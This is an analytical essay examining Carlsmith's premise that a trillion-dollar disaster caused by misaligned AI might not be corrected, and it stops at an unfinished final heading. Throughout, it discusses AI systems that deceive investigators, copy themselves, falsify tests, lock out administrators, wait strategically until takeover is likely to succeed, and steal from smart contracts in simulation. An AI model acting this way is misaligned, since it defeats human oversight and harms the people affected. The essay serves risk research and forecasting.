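# Why a trillion-dollar disaster caused by misaligned AI might not lead to correction

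## The correction premise in the 2021 report

AI developers train systems to pursue objectives, but a system can end up with different objectives from the ones its developers intended. Some researchers worry that a capable enough system with the wrong objectives would try to gain power over people, since power helps with almost any purpose, and that people might then permanently lose control. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a 2021 report written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith broke this worry into six premises and assigned a probability to each.

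The fifth premise applies to a world where AI systems have already done more than $1 trillion of damage while seeking power that nobody meant them to have. Carlsmith put 40% on the problem continuing to grow until nearly all humans have permanently lost power. That is a high number, because one might expect people who had just suffered a loss on that scale to shut the systems down, retrain them or restrict their use, and to do it well enough to work.

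All six premises concern the period up to 2070, and each one after the first assumes that the earlier ones are true. In brief:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans, and understand what power could do for them.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It is much harder to build versions that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build versions that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
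4. Some deployed systems meet situations "where they seek power in unintended and high-impact ways" because of problems with their objectives. Carlsmith's gloss on "high-impact" is "say, collectively causing >$1 trillion dollars of damage", in 2021 dollars.
5. At least some of these efforts to gain power "will scale (in aggregate) to the point of permanently disempowering ~all of humanity".
6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning roughly that it destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had.

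This section calls the fourth premise the damage condition and the fifth the correction premise. The word "say" in the damage condition makes the trillion dollars an example of high impact, not a threshold that Carlsmith defends. What counts towards the sum is a separate problem.

### What the terms cover

Carlsmith calls the systems in question APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. It engages in agentic planning if it uses models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It has strategic awareness if those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over humans and the real world. Such a system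 could predict about as well as a person can what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, makes plans but lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game.

Carlsmith deliberately set a fairly low bar for what counts as an APS system. Some APS systems might pose little threat, alone or even together, so people would not necessarily struggle to stop a system that qualifies.

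Misaligned behaviour is unintended behaviour that arises from problems with a system's objectives. If a system tries to make money on the stock market, as its designers intended, but loses money because it misjudged a share price, it is incompetent but not misaligned. Carlsmith compares misaligned behaviour to an employee stealing from the company rather than giving a bad presentation. Misaligned behaviour need not involve seeking power. He imagines a system in charge of an electrical grid that should supply two towns but, in certain storms, sends electricity to only one. People in the other town may suffer badly, but the system is not trying to acquire more computers or resist the engineers who come to fix it. Misaligned power-seeking is an active effort to gain or keep power in ways the designers did not intend, because of problems with the system's objectives.

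Carlsmith treats a trillion-dollar disaster caused by misaligned AI differently from an ordinary industrial accident because the AI might resist correction. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but a power-seeking APS system might copy itself, mislead the people investigating it, or look for human allies.

In the report, correction means that people notice a system is seeking power in unintended ways and prevent it from gaining or keeping that power. Carlsmith's easy case is a lab that notices an AI system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. The lab knows which system is responsible, controls the machine it runs on, and loses little by switching it off. In his hard case, a system has hacked into an unknown number of computers around the world and copied itself onto them. People may know exactly what has happened and still not know where all the copies are. He adds in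 a footnote that removing every copy might require something as extreme as shutting down the internet or destroying all existing computers, which people might refuse to do.

The definition is also narrower than "solving the problem". A lab that stops the Bitcoin system has corrected it, even if the same training method later produces another system with the same tendency. But the correction premise concerns the combined effect of all such episodes, so people could correct most of them and still lose if the ones they miss add up.

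Disempowerment means that nearly all humans have collectively and permanently lost power to AI systems without choosing to give it up. It doesn't require extinction or a single system that rules the world. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, a review of the report that includes Carlsmith's replies, argued that rival AI systems would hold each other in check, much as competition now restrains states and large companies. Carlsmith replied that humans compete with each other constantly and no one human has taken over the world, yet chimpanzees are still disempowered. He also described a world with several very powerful systems, each trying to maximise clicks on a different website and each strong enough to restrain the others, in which no human institution can compete with any of them. I think this answers the general point about competition, but not Aschenbrenner's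 more specific claim that humans would have enough other AI tools on their side to keep competing.

### Carlsmith's probabilities

The percentages are credences, or degrees of belief, and Carlsmith described his as unstable and subjective. Multiplying the percentages from the first premise through any later one gives the chance that all of those premises are true.

| Premise | Credence, given the earlier premises | Chance that all premises so far hold |
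|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become feasible | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe versions much harder to build | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Damage condition | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. Correction premise | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

On these numbers, the world has about a 13.5% chance of reaching the damage condition by 2070. The disaster grows into the disempowerment of humanity in 40% of those cases, or about 5.4% overall, and does not in the other 60%, or about 8.1% overall.

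The 8.1% includes more than the cases where people correct the disaster. In an appendix, Carlsmith restates the premise in positive form and gives a 60% probability to the claim that the power-seeking will not scale to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans. That claim would hold if humans fully recovered, but also if they shared power with misaligned systems they could not remove, a situation Carlsmith thought would already be "quite dire" and perhaps unstable. It would also hold if the struggle were still undecided in 2070.

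The systems might also not seek that much power. Thorstad (2026) raises this objection to the whole argument in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Most people pursue money, few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. Thorstad argues that inferring disempowerment from harmful power-seeking requires showing that AI systems would pursue power to a catastrophic degree, and he thinks the leading arguments fail to show this. A trillion dollars of damage would be evidence that some systems pursue power even when it greatly harms others, but it would not settle how far they would go if nobody stopped them.

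Carlsmith explained the 40% in only a few sentences. He saw a very big difference between a trillion dollars of damage, which he equated to about six Hurricane Katrinas, and the complete disempowerment of humanity, and he did not think the first would inevitably lead to the second, especially if AI capabilities were improving slowly. But he also wrote that once the world has reached that level of damage, and all the earlier premises are true, "things are looking dire". The world might get its act together at that point, he wrote, but this seemed to him far from certain.

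The 40% figure is Carlsmith's judgement about how two considerations balance, and he did not derive it from a model or from the record of past disasters. It still strongly affects his estimate of the chance of catastrophe. If his other five numbers stay the same, lowering the 40% to 10% reduces that chance from about 5% to 1.3%, and raising it to 80% increases the chance to about 10%. Even if correction were certain to fail, the chance would be only 12.8%, because in most of the futures he considers the damage never reaches a trillion dollars.

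The total was uncertain in other ways. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises, it ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that do not fit the six premises. He also listed ways in which a long chain of premises can mislead. One is that it is hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true, a problem of correlation that directly affects the 40% he gave the correction premise. As a check, he wrote a version with three premises, which also came out at about 5%. That version has no separate damage condition, and a single 20% covers everything from deployment to catastrophe.

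In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%. He said his probabilities had shifted but gave no new ones for the separate premises, so the 40% is still his 2021 figure. If he had changed his mind only about correction, he would have had to think it about 78% likely or more that correction would fail. Some of the increase may well have come from other premises, such as the first, on whether APS systems become feasible by 2070.

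### The wording in the later version

Carlsmith later cut the report to less than half its length for *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad. When he announced the shorter version, he kept his estimate of the overall risk above 10% and called it plausible that "whatever efforts we make to contain and correct the problem will fail".

Thorstad reproduces the premises of the shorter version, leaving out only the conditional structure and adding a label to each. His fifth premise reads "This problem will scale to the full disempowerment of humanity." It omits the words "permanently" and "in aggregate", but this only shortens the premise, since the abstract of the 2021 report already used the same sentence. Thorstad describes the 2021 argument as a slightly expanded version of the same argument.

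The more useful difference is in the fourth premise, which in this wording mentions "high-impact ways" but no sum of money. The correction premise starts from the situation described in the fourth. Without the trillion-dollar figure, a reader could picture a much smaller incident, which people might find easier to contain but also to ignore. With the fuller 2021 wording, readers are at least arguing about roughly the same disaster.

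### Early warning shots and the larger failures

This disaster differs from what Carlsmith calls a warning shot. He uses the term mainly for misaligned power-seeking that people see and correct in systems that are comparatively weak but have enough strategic awareness to seek power. Such a system might lie to its users, break out of a contained test environment, or get access to resources without permission. Researchers may provoke this behaviour on purpose, in settings they are confident they can control. Weak systems are easier to stop and worse at predicting when someone will stop them, so they tend to misbehave where they get caught. A warning shot matters for the evidence it provides, and the harm can be slight. Carlsmith wanted that evidence early, while the systems are still easy to control and researchers have time to work out what went wrong.

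The damage condition concerns deployed systems and harm that has already happened. Carlsmith expected a middle range of increasingly severe failures, in which deployed systems steal money, seize control of infrastructure or manipulate people on a large scale, but people may still manage to contain them. Because the trillion dollars is a collective total, many such failures could add up to it, and people might never correct some of them. In his replies to Aschenbrenner, Carlsmith suggested that a system that had copied itself onto the internet and was quietly making money there could become one more of the many problems the world is dealing with.

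By the time the damage condition holds, then, the early warnings have usually come and gone. Carlsmith gave the condition only 65% because he expected a good number of warning shots first, so the damage could occur only if people had not responded to them adequately. But the understanding that lets a system see the benefits of power may be closely related to the understanding that lets it see the consequences of getting caught. If so, he noted, the period of open and clumsy power-seeking could be very short, or might not happen, and the trillion-dollar disaster could itself be the first clear warning people get.

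Aschenbrenner used "warning shot" in a wider sense, for an event frightening enough to change policy. He imagined people shutting down the rogue system, imposing a moratorium on others like it, and using narrower AI tools to work on alignment in the meantime. If AI caused damage on the order of climate change, he thought, people would very likely be able to stop it from taking over the world. Carlsmith agreed that help from early, less dangerous systems was one of the main ways things could go well, but he doubted the moratorium would come in time. A system would have to be capable enough to scare the world into halting a broad and profitable industry, but not capable enough to disempower humanity, and he suspected this might be "a narrow band". How long AI systems stay in that band depends on how quickly their capabilities are rising when the damage occurs.

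## What a trillion dollars of damage includes

A trillion dollars of damage from misaligned AI could describe very different disasters, some much easier to correct than others. The wording of the damage condition rules out some kinds of loss but allows many others.

### The wording, clause by clause

The damage must come from deployed systems. Carlsmith defines deployment as the point where a system leaves the developer's laboratory or testing environment and gains influence in the real world, even if only through people following its instructions. He treats this as a single moment, like a product launch, though he accepts that access often widens gradually. If a system breaks out of its training environment and gains power outside, he calls this "unintentional deployment", so on a natural reading the resulting harm counts.

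The damage must also come from unintended power-seeking. That excludes the blackouts in the electrical-grid example, where the system never tries to gain power. It also seems to exclude money that a criminal gang steals with an obedient AI system, since Carlsmith sets aside cases where AI empowers the wrong people. He still counts power-seeking as unintended when a company thought it quite likely and deployed the system anyway, though he concedes that counting it this way "isn't particularly principled".

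Damage counts only if problems with the system's objectives caused it. Carlsmith has no rigorous test for telling these problems from other faults, and he doubts that the distinction will always be clear. Suppose a trading system buys far more computing power than its owners authorised, makes some bad trades with it, and sets off a market crash. Even if everyone agreed on the facts, it might be unclear how much of the loss to count.

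Finally, because the total is collective, the damage can come from one system or from thousands of unrelated ones, and it can build up over an afternoon or over decades, as long as it reaches a trillion dollars by 2070. There is also no upper limit. In a March 2022 talk, *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, Carlsmith put the condition as "a trillion dollars of damage or more". The wording does not require that anyone has noticed the damage, or that it has stopped.

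### Four ways to reach a trillion dollars

The easiest case to imagine is a single vivid disaster. *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), a critical review by Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes Carlsmith's replies. In one reply, Carlsmith imagines a rogue AI that crashes the financial system and tries to kill everyone with a biological weapon. It kills 50 million people before humans regain control through extreme efforts such as turning off the entire internet and destroying large numbers of computers. Everyone would know about the disaster, and Carlsmith could readily imagine research bans and intense international coordination afterwards.

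This example would give the public a very clear event to respond to, but its losses would run to many trillions of dollars. It is therefore a poor guide to how people would react to damage that only just meets the condition. A closer example would be a system that disrupted a major payment network for several weeks, causing a trillion dollars of damage and few deaths.

Ten thousand incidents of $100 million each also add up to a trillion dollars. In one, an AI system at a shipping company might divert money to rent extra servers, and in another, a system at a hospital chain might lock out the administrators who are trying to replace it. Spread over twenty years, that would be about ten incidents a week worldwide, costing $50 billion a year. Societies tolerate larger annual losses from other causes. Carlsmith puts the direct cost of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes at about $20 billion, 200 times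 the cost of one of these incidents.

Insurers and courts would deal with the incidents one at a time, and engineers might even correct every system involved. The total would pass a trillion dollars without any particular day standing out, and nobody would know it had unless someone had been counting incidents from different companies and countries in the same category.

This case also weakens one of Carlsmith's reasons for thinking the damage condition might not be met. He expected companies and governments to have strong incentives to avoid mistakes that together cost trillions of dollars. A company has a strong incentive to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake, but a much weaker one to avoid a $100 million mistake, especially if other people bear part of the cost.

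Damage can also go unnoticed for years. Suppose that AI systems managing accounts at many institutions divert $100 billion a year, about a thousandth of world output, for ten years. They might use shell companies or impersonate humans. Carlsmith lists both as ways for a system to hide what it is doing. The total reaches a trillion dollars in year ten. If auditors discover the theft in year fifteen, people will have gone five years without knowing that the trillion-dollar disaster in the correction premise had already happened.

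Sabotage could stay hidden in a similar way. A system might falsify engineering tests so that its owners keep using it, and people might blame the resulting failures on bad luck. By the time the truth came out and gave the public something clear to respond to, the money might be gone, investigators would be working from old records, and the systems would have had years to gain more power.

The last case is the first stage of a takeover. AI systems start seizing data centres, automated factories and communications, and the damage passes a trillion dollars and keeps growing. Carlsmith wrote in his replies to Soares that basically any story of AI catastrophe implies a trillion dollars of damage. The damage condition therefore covers even a takeover in which humans lose within days of the total passing a trillion dollars.

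People would probably notice a takeover of this kind while it was happening, but noticing it would not guarantee them enough time to act. The disaster might also damage the institutions that would need to respond. Carlsmith's list of ways for AI systems to gain influence includes compromising governments, financial institutions and law-enforcement agencies, and the channels they use to share information.

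Of these four cases, only the vivid disaster reliably gives the public a clear event that is already over. The 40% that Carlsmith gave the correction premise has to cover all four, so it is in effect an average weighted by how likely each kind of disaster is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that correction fails 20% of the time after a vivid disaster and 50% of the time otherwise. If a third of trillion-dollar disasters are vivid, the average is 40%. Someone who pictured only the vivid kind would say 20%, even if they agreed with Carlsmith about how any particular disaster would turn out.

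*Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023) reports estimates that the forecasting company Good Judgment collected from superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. They gave the damage condition a probability of 25% and the correction premise 5%, while Carlsmith, who wrote the report, had given them 65% and 40%. Part of the gap may come from picturing a single enormous disaster, which could make the damage seem less likely and correction easier. The numbers don't show whether the superforecasters read the condition that way, and the superforecasters may just have had more faith in human institutions. They also rated the first three premises higher than Carlsmith did, so their medians still imply about a 10% chance of trillion-dollar damage by 2070, not far below his 13.5%.

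### How large the sum is

Carlsmith listed three disasters for scale. Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, cost about $160 billion in 2021 dollars, and the Chernobyl nuclear accident cost about $770 billion. He also cited an estimate by the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers that Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion. A trillion dollars is therefore about 1.3 times the cost of Chernobyl and about a sixteenth of the Covid-19 estimate.

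These figures measure different things. About half of the Covid estimate is lost output, and the rest is a dollar value assigned to early deaths and poor health. The Katrina figure is mostly property damage. Carlsmith does not say which method to use for AI, and the choice could easily double or halve the total. Stolen money is a loss to its owner but does not by itself make the world poorer, so the hidden theft of a trillion dollars meets the damage condition only if transfers count as damage.

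World output in 2021 was roughly $97 trillion at market exchange rates, so a trillion dollars was about 1% of it, or about four days' production. The share is a little smaller now. The International Monetary Fund's April *World Economic Outlook* (2026) projected growth of 3.1% for this year, assuming the war in the Middle East stays limited. If the world economy had grown at that rate every year since 2021, it would now produce about $113 trillion in 2021 dollars, and a trillion would be just under 0.9% of that.

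Carlsmith set the threshold in 2021 dollars, so inflation doesn't affect it, but it shrinks relative to the economy as real output grows. With output at $113 trillion in 2026 and growing at a yearly rate *g*, the threshold's share of output after *t* years is 1 / (113 × (1 + *g*)^*t*). The table shows this share for growth of 3.1% and for two much faster rates that represent an economy transformed by AI.

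| Yearly growth from 2026 | Output doubles every | $1 trillion as a share of output in 2036 | Share falls to 0.1% in about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1% | 23 years | 0.65% | 2097 |
| 10% | 7 years | 0.34% | 2049 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 0.06% | 2034 |

The faster growth rates are only illustrations. Carlsmith noted that financial markets and academic economists generally seem to think extreme AI-driven growth is less likely than he does. But the damage condition assumes a world that already has APS systems and strong incentives to use them, and fast growth is more likely in that world than it is overall. Even at 3.1% annual growth, a trillion dollars in 2070 would be only 0.23% of world output. That is about the same share as $220 billion was in 2021, which is less than one and a half times the damage from Hurricane Katrina.

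Economic growth makes the damage condition easier to satisfy, since there is more wealth to steal or destroy, and it makes the loss less of a shock. A smaller shock would probably bring a weaker response. But the loss would also be weaker evidence that the systems responsible were close to being able to take over, so growth could raise or lower the chance of correction.

Soares had already said in 2021 that a trillion dollars of damage was "not all that huge a number these days", and he was happy to argue about $10 trillion instead. He thought Covid had cost about that much, and he did not expect even Covid to make governments take biological risks seriously. With ordinary growth of 3.1% a year, the $10 trillion threshold would not fall to 1% of world output until the 2090s, but with growth of 30% a year it would fall that far in 2034.

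### What a dollar total leaves out

A trillion dollars of damage could involve no deaths or a great many. When US agencies weigh the costs and benefits of regulations, they commonly value preventing one death at around $10 million. At that value, 100,000 deaths alone would amount to a trillion dollars, but the same disaster might fall far short if only lost property and output were counted. Counting only those losses also gives the most weight to rich places, so closing a major stock exchange for a week could count for more than a famine in a poor country.

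Deaths may still affect how people react more than financial losses do. In his 2022 talk, Carlsmith said he thought people would find it interesting if an AI broke out of a lab and stole a lot of cryptocurrency, and would wonder how it had happened, but that they would "sit up straight" if an AI killed people. An incident that killed a few people but did little financial damage might therefore do more to prompt a response than a trillion dollars of theft, although Carlsmith doubted that even the attention drawn by deaths would be enough to stop the problem from coming back.

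The total is also a poor measure of how much control people have lost. Suppose one system steals a trillion dollars, but banks freeze the accounts within a week and engineers shut the system down. Another causes no financial loss but has hidden copies of itself in several countries and secretly shaped the training of its successors. The second system is much more dangerous, but only the first meets the damage condition.

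Many of the acts that Carlsmith lists as power-seeking need not cause any measurable loss. A system might mislead people about its goals, coordinate secretly with other AI systems, or make people more reliant on it. He also points out that a system could gain power mainly by peaceful means, such as selling goods and services that people want. In that case world output might rise while control passed from humans to AI. Other misaligned power-seeking is not very worrying. He borrows the example of a robot police officer that pins down the wrong person but otherwise does what humans tell it.

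Carlsmith remarked to Soares that basically any AI catastrophe implies a trillion dollars of damage. That may be true of the catastrophe as a whole, but if AI systems gain power peacefully, by being useful, the large losses might begin only once the systems no longer need human cooperation. By then, people would already have missed their best chances to correct them.

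## How much time is left after the damage

After a trillion-dollar disaster, people can correct the AI systems behind it only if those systems cannot yet do something much worse. The response window is the time between recognisable damage on that scale and the point when humans can no longer regain control. Its length depends on how fast AI capabilities are rising and whether the systems waited to act until they were likely to win. Nate Soares doubted that there would usually be a window.

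### The narrow-band argument

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares argued that few systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone. Carlsmith had suspected something similar when he told Aschenbrenner that AI might not stay frightening but beatable for long. Soares went further and expected AI to pass through that stage so quickly that people would rarely have a survivable disaster of this size to respond to.

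Soares reasoned that a small gain in the quality of thinking can sharply increase what it achieves. He thought he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work from trained software engineers that he could not do with a million hours from six-year-olds. Similarly, developers might spend years bringing AI from the level of a rat to the level of a monkey in some field, then pass the threshold that matters in a weekend. His main example was a microscopic machine that spreads unnoticed until it can kill everyone at once. Working out 90% of how such a machine would operate would not let a system build one with 90% of the effect.

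The argument also depends on the last step to takeover being mostly thinking rather than physical work. Soares believed it would be, since anyone with an internet connection can get money anonymously and hire people to do physical work without meeting them. Carlsmith noted that developing a new technology can take laboratories, workers and experiments, which other people may notice. He also told Soares that sudden takeover scenarios are harder to construct without nanotechnology, biotechnology or almost unlimited hacking. If the physical steps were slow, a system might be able to do enormous damage for months or years before it had the equipment to take over.

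Carlsmith's main reply was that technologies usually improve gradually. Flying is sharply different from not flying, but the first aeroplanes, in 1903, flew only hundreds of feet, and engineers needed time to extend that to the roughly 1,600 miles it takes to cross the Atlantic. Microsoft Word also improved with each version. He found the example of the six-year-olds more convincing. He thought it plausible that a model with ten times as many parameters, the numbers that developers adjust in training, could think much better than the one before it.

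Soares answered that getting 90% of the way to a design for saving the world would allow impressive things but would not "90%-save the world". That may be right about saving the world, but an attempt to destroy it can do great damage without fully succeeding. If a pathogen meant to kill everyone killed one person in a thousand, about eight million people would die, and the damage would far exceed a trillion dollars. A failed attempt can cause a trillion-dollar disaster even when the system was only a small step from complete success.

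The claim that the band is narrow is also about individual systems. Thousands of smaller incidents could add up to a trillion dollars of damage without any of the systems involved being close to being able to kill everyone, so the claim gives no reason to think that such damage would be rare or come late.

Even so, Carlsmith was sympathetic. He told Soares he had been thinking about revising his probability for the correction premise, because the scenarios with a trillion dollars of damage might overlap more than he had assumed with those where humanity loses all power.

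### A rough calculation of the window

A simple model shows how the pace of progress affects the time available. Suppose AI systems have just become able to do a trillion dollars of damage, and that the damage they could do doubles every *T* months. Suppose also that humans can no longer recover once that potential damage is *k* times as large. Then:

response window = *T* × log₂(*k*)

Here log₂(*k*) is the number of doublings it takes to multiply something by *k*. If *k* is 1,000, the potential damage at the end of the window is a thousand trillion dollars, or about ten years of world output at the 2021 level. Getting there from one trillion dollars takes about ten doublings, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

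| Potential damage doubles every | *k* = 10 | *k* = 100 | *k* = 1,000 | *k* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week | 3 weeks | 7 weeks | 10 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Month | 3 months | 7 months | 10 months | 13 months |
| Six months | 1.7 years | 3.3 years | 5 years | 6.6 years |

The value of *k* is a guess, but it matters less than the doubling time. The window shrinks to a third if humans lose control at $10 trillion rather than a thousand trillion, but to one twenty-sixth if potential damage doubles every week rather than every six months.

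Potential damage also depends on the defences available at the time. Carlsmith expected a world with APS systems to have much better ways of detecting and constraining AI, some of which would use AI. If defences improved as fast as the means of attack, potential damage might not grow.

The assumption that potential damage doubles smoothly is a poor one if Soares is right about thresholds. Potential damage could stay near a trillion dollars for a year and then jump past the point of no return, with no intermediate stage to alert anyone. AI systems' behaviour can also change suddenly. The Alignment Newsletter (2021) described experiments in which researchers gave AI systems nine flawed measures of success and then made the systems more powerful. In four of the nine cases, a moderate increase in power made the systems exploit the flaw drastically more.

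The doubling time might also change during the window. Soares thought that an AI that had escaped control could improve itself and become more dangerous surprisingly quickly. Growth could instead slow if developers stopped training stronger systems or the easiest targets ran out.

### How fast AI was improving in 2025 and 2026

Nobody measures potential damage directly. The closest thing to a measure in dollars comes from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency without a person approving each transaction. In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working in research programmes run by MATS and Anthropic, reported how much AI models could steal in simulation from copies of contracts that real thieves had robbed. To make sure the models had not memorised the answers, they looked separately at contracts robbed after the models' training data ended. On those,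 the simulated takings rose from $5,000 to $4.6 million in a year, doubling about every 1.3 months.

That is about a 900-fold increase, close to the thousandfold increase in the calculation above. At the same rate, the response window would last 13 months. But two flaws accounted for 92% of the money, and the amount taken depended mainly on how much the contracts held. The researchers expected the doubling to level off eventually. They also tried two models on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. The models found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total, and running one of the models cost $3,476.

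One result fits Soares's view that small differences in ability can matter a lot. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both exploited the same flaw, so they would have scored equally on a count of successful attacks. But Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million and GPT-5 took $1.12 million, because Opus 4.5 attacked many more of the contracts that shared the flaw.

Broader measures of ability have grown more slowly. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures software ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete in 50% of attempts, where length is how long a human expert would take. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), applies a similar method to hacking but requires success in 80% of attempts. The last column of the table shows how long the response window would be if potential damage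 doubled at the same rate as each measure.

| Measure | Doubling time | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Software tasks, models since 2019 (METR) | 196 days | 5.4 years |
| Software tasks, models since 2023 (METR) | 131 days | 3.6 years |
| Software tasks, models since 2024 (METR) | 89 days | 2.4 years |
| Hacking tasks, November 2025 estimate (AISI) | 8 months | 6.7 years |
| Hacking tasks, February 2026 estimate (AISI) | 4.7 months | 3.9 years |
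| Simulated theft from smart contracts (Xiao and colleagues) | 1.3 months | 13 months |

A model that can do tasks twice as long cannot necessarily do twice as much damage. If potential damage grew with the square of task length, the windows based on task length would be half as long. If good security stopped most attacks, the windows could be much longer. AISI warned that its results do not show how models would perform against well-defended systems. The windows also depend on which tasks are used to measure the doubling time. For models since 2023, METR's older set of tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days rather than 131.

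Progress also sped up during this period. After AISI's February estimate, two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did substantially better than even the faster trend predicted. *METR time horizons now 10x year* argued that progress would probably slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards success, accounted for a sizable share of computing spending. But by May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reported no sign of a slowdown, and warned that its tasks could no longer give reliable measurements above 16 hours, a limit the best models were reaching.

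Some of the progress came in jumps. A later version of Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks on company networks, including one that no model had completed before. The developer had not released a new model between the two versions, so even someone watching every release could have missed the change.

The more recent of these estimates imply a window of roughly one to four years, which falls between the cases of monthly and six-monthly doubling. None of them supports steady weekly doubling. But they describe progress in 2025 and 2026, and the window might open when AI systems do much more of the work of improving AI. Carlsmith saw this as one way capabilities could start rising very rapidly, leaving people less time to learn from failures and make corrections.

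A longer window would also give more people time to obtain equally dangerous systems. In mid-2026, AISI found that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, was only four to seven months behind the leading closed models at hacking. That delay might limit the most dangerous abilities to a few people throughout a ten-week window, but it would not do so throughout a five-year window.

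Soares said the world is already in the endgame by the time AI can contribute significantly to its own progress. He thought survival depends much less on whether this period lasts three months or three years than on how well people have prepared for it, since extra time helps only if they have something useful to do with it.

### Why a capable system might wait

The calculation starts when AI systems become able to do a trillion dollars of damage, but they might not do that damage until later. Carlsmith argued that as systems get better at predicting the consequences of their actions, they should make fewer attempts to gain power that people would detect and correct. People may also get better at detecting such attempts. Even so, a misaligned system might behave well for a long time after deployment because openly seeking power is not yet worth the risk.

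Because of this strategic waiting, part of the time for correction passes before anyone knows it has begun. If systems hold back until they could do *w* trillion dollars of damage, the time left when they act is *T* × log₂(*k*/*w*). With *k* at 1,000 and *w* at 32, five of the ten doublings have already happened by then. If potential damage doubles every month, people have five months instead of ten.

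A visible attempt to gain power therefore suggests that the system misjudged its chances, had good reason to expect success, or had little to lose. If a system expects its developers to replace it next week, even a 10% chance of success could be better than waiting. People might not be able to tell during a disaster which explanation was right.

The disaster could also prompt other systems to act. Carlsmith suggested that a system might stop cooperating once other misaligned systems had disrupted human civilisation enough to change what that system stood to gain or lose. People could then have to deal with systems that had caused none of the original damage.

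Aschenbrenner, who gave the correction premise a 20% probability, thought the most serious scenarios depended on either explosive growth in capability or long-running deception by many systems. He found the deception implausible because the systems would all have to seem harmless through testing and years of use, with many chances for one to slip up or expose another. Carlsmith replied that the systems would not need a shared plan. If nobody knew how to align APS systems, many could be misaligned for the same reason, and each could deceive people for its own purposes.

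A more hopeful possibility is that the first AI systems to try to take power will be the ones that most overestimate their chances, just as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated what the item was worth. Most of these attempts would fail, and people would get a warning from systems that were not yet strong enough to succeed.

How much time is left depends on how badly the systems misjudge their chances of success. Suppose each has a true chance of 10% but tries only if it thinks the chance is at least 50%. If their estimates follow a bell curve around the truth with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, about 23 systems in every thousand will try, and 90% of those attempts will fail. If the standard deviation is 10 points, only about one system in 30,000 will try, and the rate reaches 23 in a thousand only when the true chance has risen to 30%. More accurate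 systems therefore make fewer early mistakes, but the attempts they do make are more likely to succeed.

Even with the larger errors, people would have to respond well to the first failures. If all 23 systems tried independently and nobody intervened, there would be about a 91% chance that at least one succeeded. Real systems would not be fully independent. Copies of the same model would tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand copies might all wait, or all try at once.

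Overconfident systems are also less likely to cause a trillion-dollar disaster. Developers will be trying to stop them, and the clumsiest systems are the easiest to stop, so many of their attempts would end as minor incidents. The better developers are at stopping these attempts, the more capable a system has to be to get past them.

Overconfidence makes survivable disasters more likely than the narrow-band argument suggests. But after a failed attempt, investigators would know that one system had tried too early without knowing how many others of similar ability were still waiting.

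### The response to the Boeing 737 MAX crashes

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how quickly institutions can act against a dangerous product. Carlsmith dates its two crashes to 2017, when the aircraft entered service, but they happened in October 2018 and March 2019.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused the flight-control software to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on 6 November, and the next day the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered them to add pilot instructions to their flight manuals. Boeing also began revising the software, while airlines kept flying the same model. In December, an internal FAA analysis estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet.

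The new software was still not ready on 10 March 2019, when Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. China grounded its 737 MAX aircraft the next day, and the European Union's regulator followed on 12 March. The FAA at first said the aircraft was airworthy, but it ordered a grounding on 13 March, citing evidence from the crash site and new satellite data. It lifted the order in November 2020.

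The US grounded the planes three days after the second crash, but 135 days after the first. That is almost twice the ten-week window, a little under half the ten-month window, and about 7% of the five-year window. The lasting repair took about two years from the first crash, so it would have fit only within the five-year window. Legislation can take a similar amount of time. The United States passed its main financial reform 22 months after Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008.

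Regulators also had an easier job than they would have with a misaligned APS system. They knew which aircraft to ground and had the legal power to do it, and the aircraft could not hide or copy themselves. Each aircraft was also no more dangerous in March than in October. If potential damage from AI doubled every month, it would have grown more than twentyfold between the first crash and the US grounding. Regulators responded quickly in March partly because this was the second new aircraft of the same type to crash soon after take-off, which gave investigators an obvious reason to suspect the aircraft itself almost at once.

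## Recognising misaligned power-seeking as the cause

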